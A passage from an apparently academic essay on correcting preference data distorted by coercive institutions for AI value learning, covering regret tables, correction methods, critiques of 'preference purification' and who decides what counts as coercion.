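The single figure is precise only because of an assumption that the enrollment data can't confirm. Anyone who doubts that assumption can still use the wider ranges. For coerced records, an analyst could publish a similar table showing how the estimate changes with the assumed penalty.

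A range can be enough to make a good decision. Suppose a new owner abolishes the factory's penalty and asks an AI scheduler whether to keep signing everyone up for rallies. The scheduler can infer from the old attendance sheets only that the workers' preference for attending is between +2 and −3. It could also let each worker decide privately, but the paperwork would subtract 0.2 from the result. The table shows regret relative to the best possible result, in which each worker attends exactly when they want to and there is no paperwork.

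| Action | Regret if preference is +2 | Regret if preference is −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign everyone up | 0 | 3 |
| Sign nobody up | 2 | 0 |
| Let each worker decide in private | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Letting workers decide is not the best action at either end of the range, but it is nearly as good as the best one whatever the workers want. If a private choice weren't possible, signing nobody up would be the more cautious option, because its worst-case regret is 2 rather than 3.

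The answer would be different if the penalty were still in force. A worker who prefers staying home by 1 but faces an expected penalty of 3 is better off going to the rally. An AI assistant that declined the invitation for her based on her corrected preference could get her punished. Her actual choice is a better guide to what the assistant should do for her on Saturday, though her corrected preference is still evidence about which rules she would want.

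Abdel Sadek and colleagues also cite research on identifying every reward function that fits a person's behavior. A natural next step is to use that set to choose actions that would be acceptable whatever the institution's penalties had been, but this remains a proposal for coerced data.

### Matching corrections to distortions

The five ways an institution can enter the data call for different evidence, and each correction leaves some error behind:

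| What the institution did | Data needed | Correction | Error left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed options | A list of what people could really do | Compare each choice only with those options | Nothing shows how people would rank options they never had |
| Penalized options | Enforcement records from places or periods with different risks | Estimate preferences and penalties together | People may have misjudged the risk, or preferences may differ between places |
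| Made people misstate their views | Answers given in safety, some of them repeated | Replace or adjust the public answers | Some people won't trust the protection, and those who can be reached may be unusual |
| Removed records | How likely each group was to write, and its texts to survive | Reweight the surviving texts | Groups that left no texts stay invisible |
| Changed preferences | Records of the same people under different conditions | Estimate a separate preference for each period | The data can't show which preference should count |

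Using the wrong row can make an estimate worse. If workers have come to like rallies, an analyst who corrects for a large penalty that doesn't exist will replace their true preference with a false one. When several distortions occur together, the order of the corrections matters. An analyst should reweight the surviving posts to account for missing ones before estimating how many people praise the government out of fear. Otherwise, the estimate will describe only the people whose posts survived.

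Parts of this process already exist in AI research, including screening raters, learning what errors people make and updating a model with new participants. The tests described here didn't combine these parts or apply them to records made under threat. A developer would therefore have to show that the combined method works, perhaps by creating artificial records with known preferences and penalties and checking whether the method recovers them. Success would show that the method works when its assumptions are true, but it would be harder to show that they are true of a real country.

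### Is there an undistorted person underneath?

Some critics think the whole project rests on a mistaken view of people. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize economists who try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning and treat that choice as what she really wants. They argue that these economists imagine a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell but don't explain how that agent would arrive at consistent preferences.

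Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The two figures are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which is too high or too low. They also imagine a man with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, who is otherwise ordinary. In a cafeteria, he might still be more likely to take the cream cake if it were at the front of the counter, because better reasoning wouldn't determine how much he should care about cake.

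The objection is much weaker when the distortion is a threat. The analyst needs to know what the worker at the rally would choose if nobody punished her for staying home, which could be observed if the factory ended the punishments. She hasn't made an error, so the analyst doesn't need to imagine a more rational version of her. Infante and colleagues accept that some underlying preferences are fairly uncontroversial, such as a preference for paying less for the same electricity. Not wanting to be punished seems equally safe to assume. The objection also does little to undermine corrections for missing options or deleted posts.

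This problem is more serious for misstated opinions. A woman may feel warmly toward the government among enthusiastic colleagues and coolly toward it at home, and be sincere in both places. She then has no single private opinion. An analyst can still prefer the answer she gives in safety, on the grounds that nobody should gain support by frightening people, but this is a moral reason and doesn't show that the answer is more truly hers.

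Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts much of the criticism but defends Bernheim and Rangel's rule. She holds that people start with desires about features of their options, such as taste, health and price, and form an overall preference only when they have to choose. Their desires may not determine how to trade off these features, so there may be no correct ranking of the cake and a banana. The rule suits this account because it leaves such pairs unranked. Thoma adds that overriding a person's choice should require strong evidence that it was a mistake. *The econ within or the econ above* offers another defense, based on whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than on how an inner agent would reason.

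Neither defense helps much when an institution has changed what people want. The school that steered girls toward secretarial work may have shaped their desires about pay, status and independence as well as their choice of job, and those desires might be perfectly consistent with one another. There is no untouched set of desires to recover, so the goal in the last row of the table is an estimate for each period, not a true preference.

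### Who decides what counts as coercion?

Every correction requires someone to decide which institutions distort the data, and that person gains some power over the result. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 statements about a religious dress code, 700 in favor and 300 against. If the analyst decides that the supporters were coerced and drops their statements, all the remaining statements oppose the code. A government could do the reverse by dismissing its critics as victims of foreign propaganda.

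A fairer rule would drop statements based on the conditions in which people made them, regardless of what they said. Suppose 600 of the statements come from towns where patrols punish people who break the code, and 500 of those are in favor. In the other towns, 200 statements are in favor and 200 against. Dropping every statement from the patrolled towns, including the 100 from opponents, reduces support from 70 to 50 percent. An even split doesn't show that the code was unpopular, and it may not be the right figure for the patrolled towns, where people may have been more religious to begin with.

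Bernheim and Rangel want economists to state such exclusions openly, justify them with evidence, and show doubters how the results change when the excluded choices are put back. Here the analyst would publish both 70 and 50 percent. That makes the judgment visible, but someone still has to decide to count a patrol, but not a sermon, as coercion.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare leaving decisions like this to experts with leaving them to the people the AI system affects. Because reasonable people disagree about values, experts can't prove that their answer is correct, and imposing it may itself be an illegitimate form of coercion. Giving everyone affected a say is meant to make the decision legitimate without such proof. Steingrüber and Baum are unsure whether this works, and suggest combining expert judgment with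 public participation and safeguards against a monopoly on AI.

Public participation is harder under coercive institutions because people who can't safely criticize a patrol can't safely vote to label it coercive, and people who grew up with it may see nothing to label. Exiles can speak more freely but don't represent everyone at home. Exiles and residents, with the residents interviewed under protection, could identify the pressures they faced, and outside researchers could check those accounts against laws and punishment records. No group could then remove opinions from the data just by calling them coerced.

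How people in power use a corrected estimate also matters. Suppose an AI system concludes that most women in the patrolled towns would ignore the dress code if nobody punished them. A government could use this to justify ending the patrols or banning the clothes the code requires. If the estimate is wrong, women can still dress as before once the patrols end, whereas a ban replaces one form of coercion with another and stops the women's behavior from revealing the mistake.
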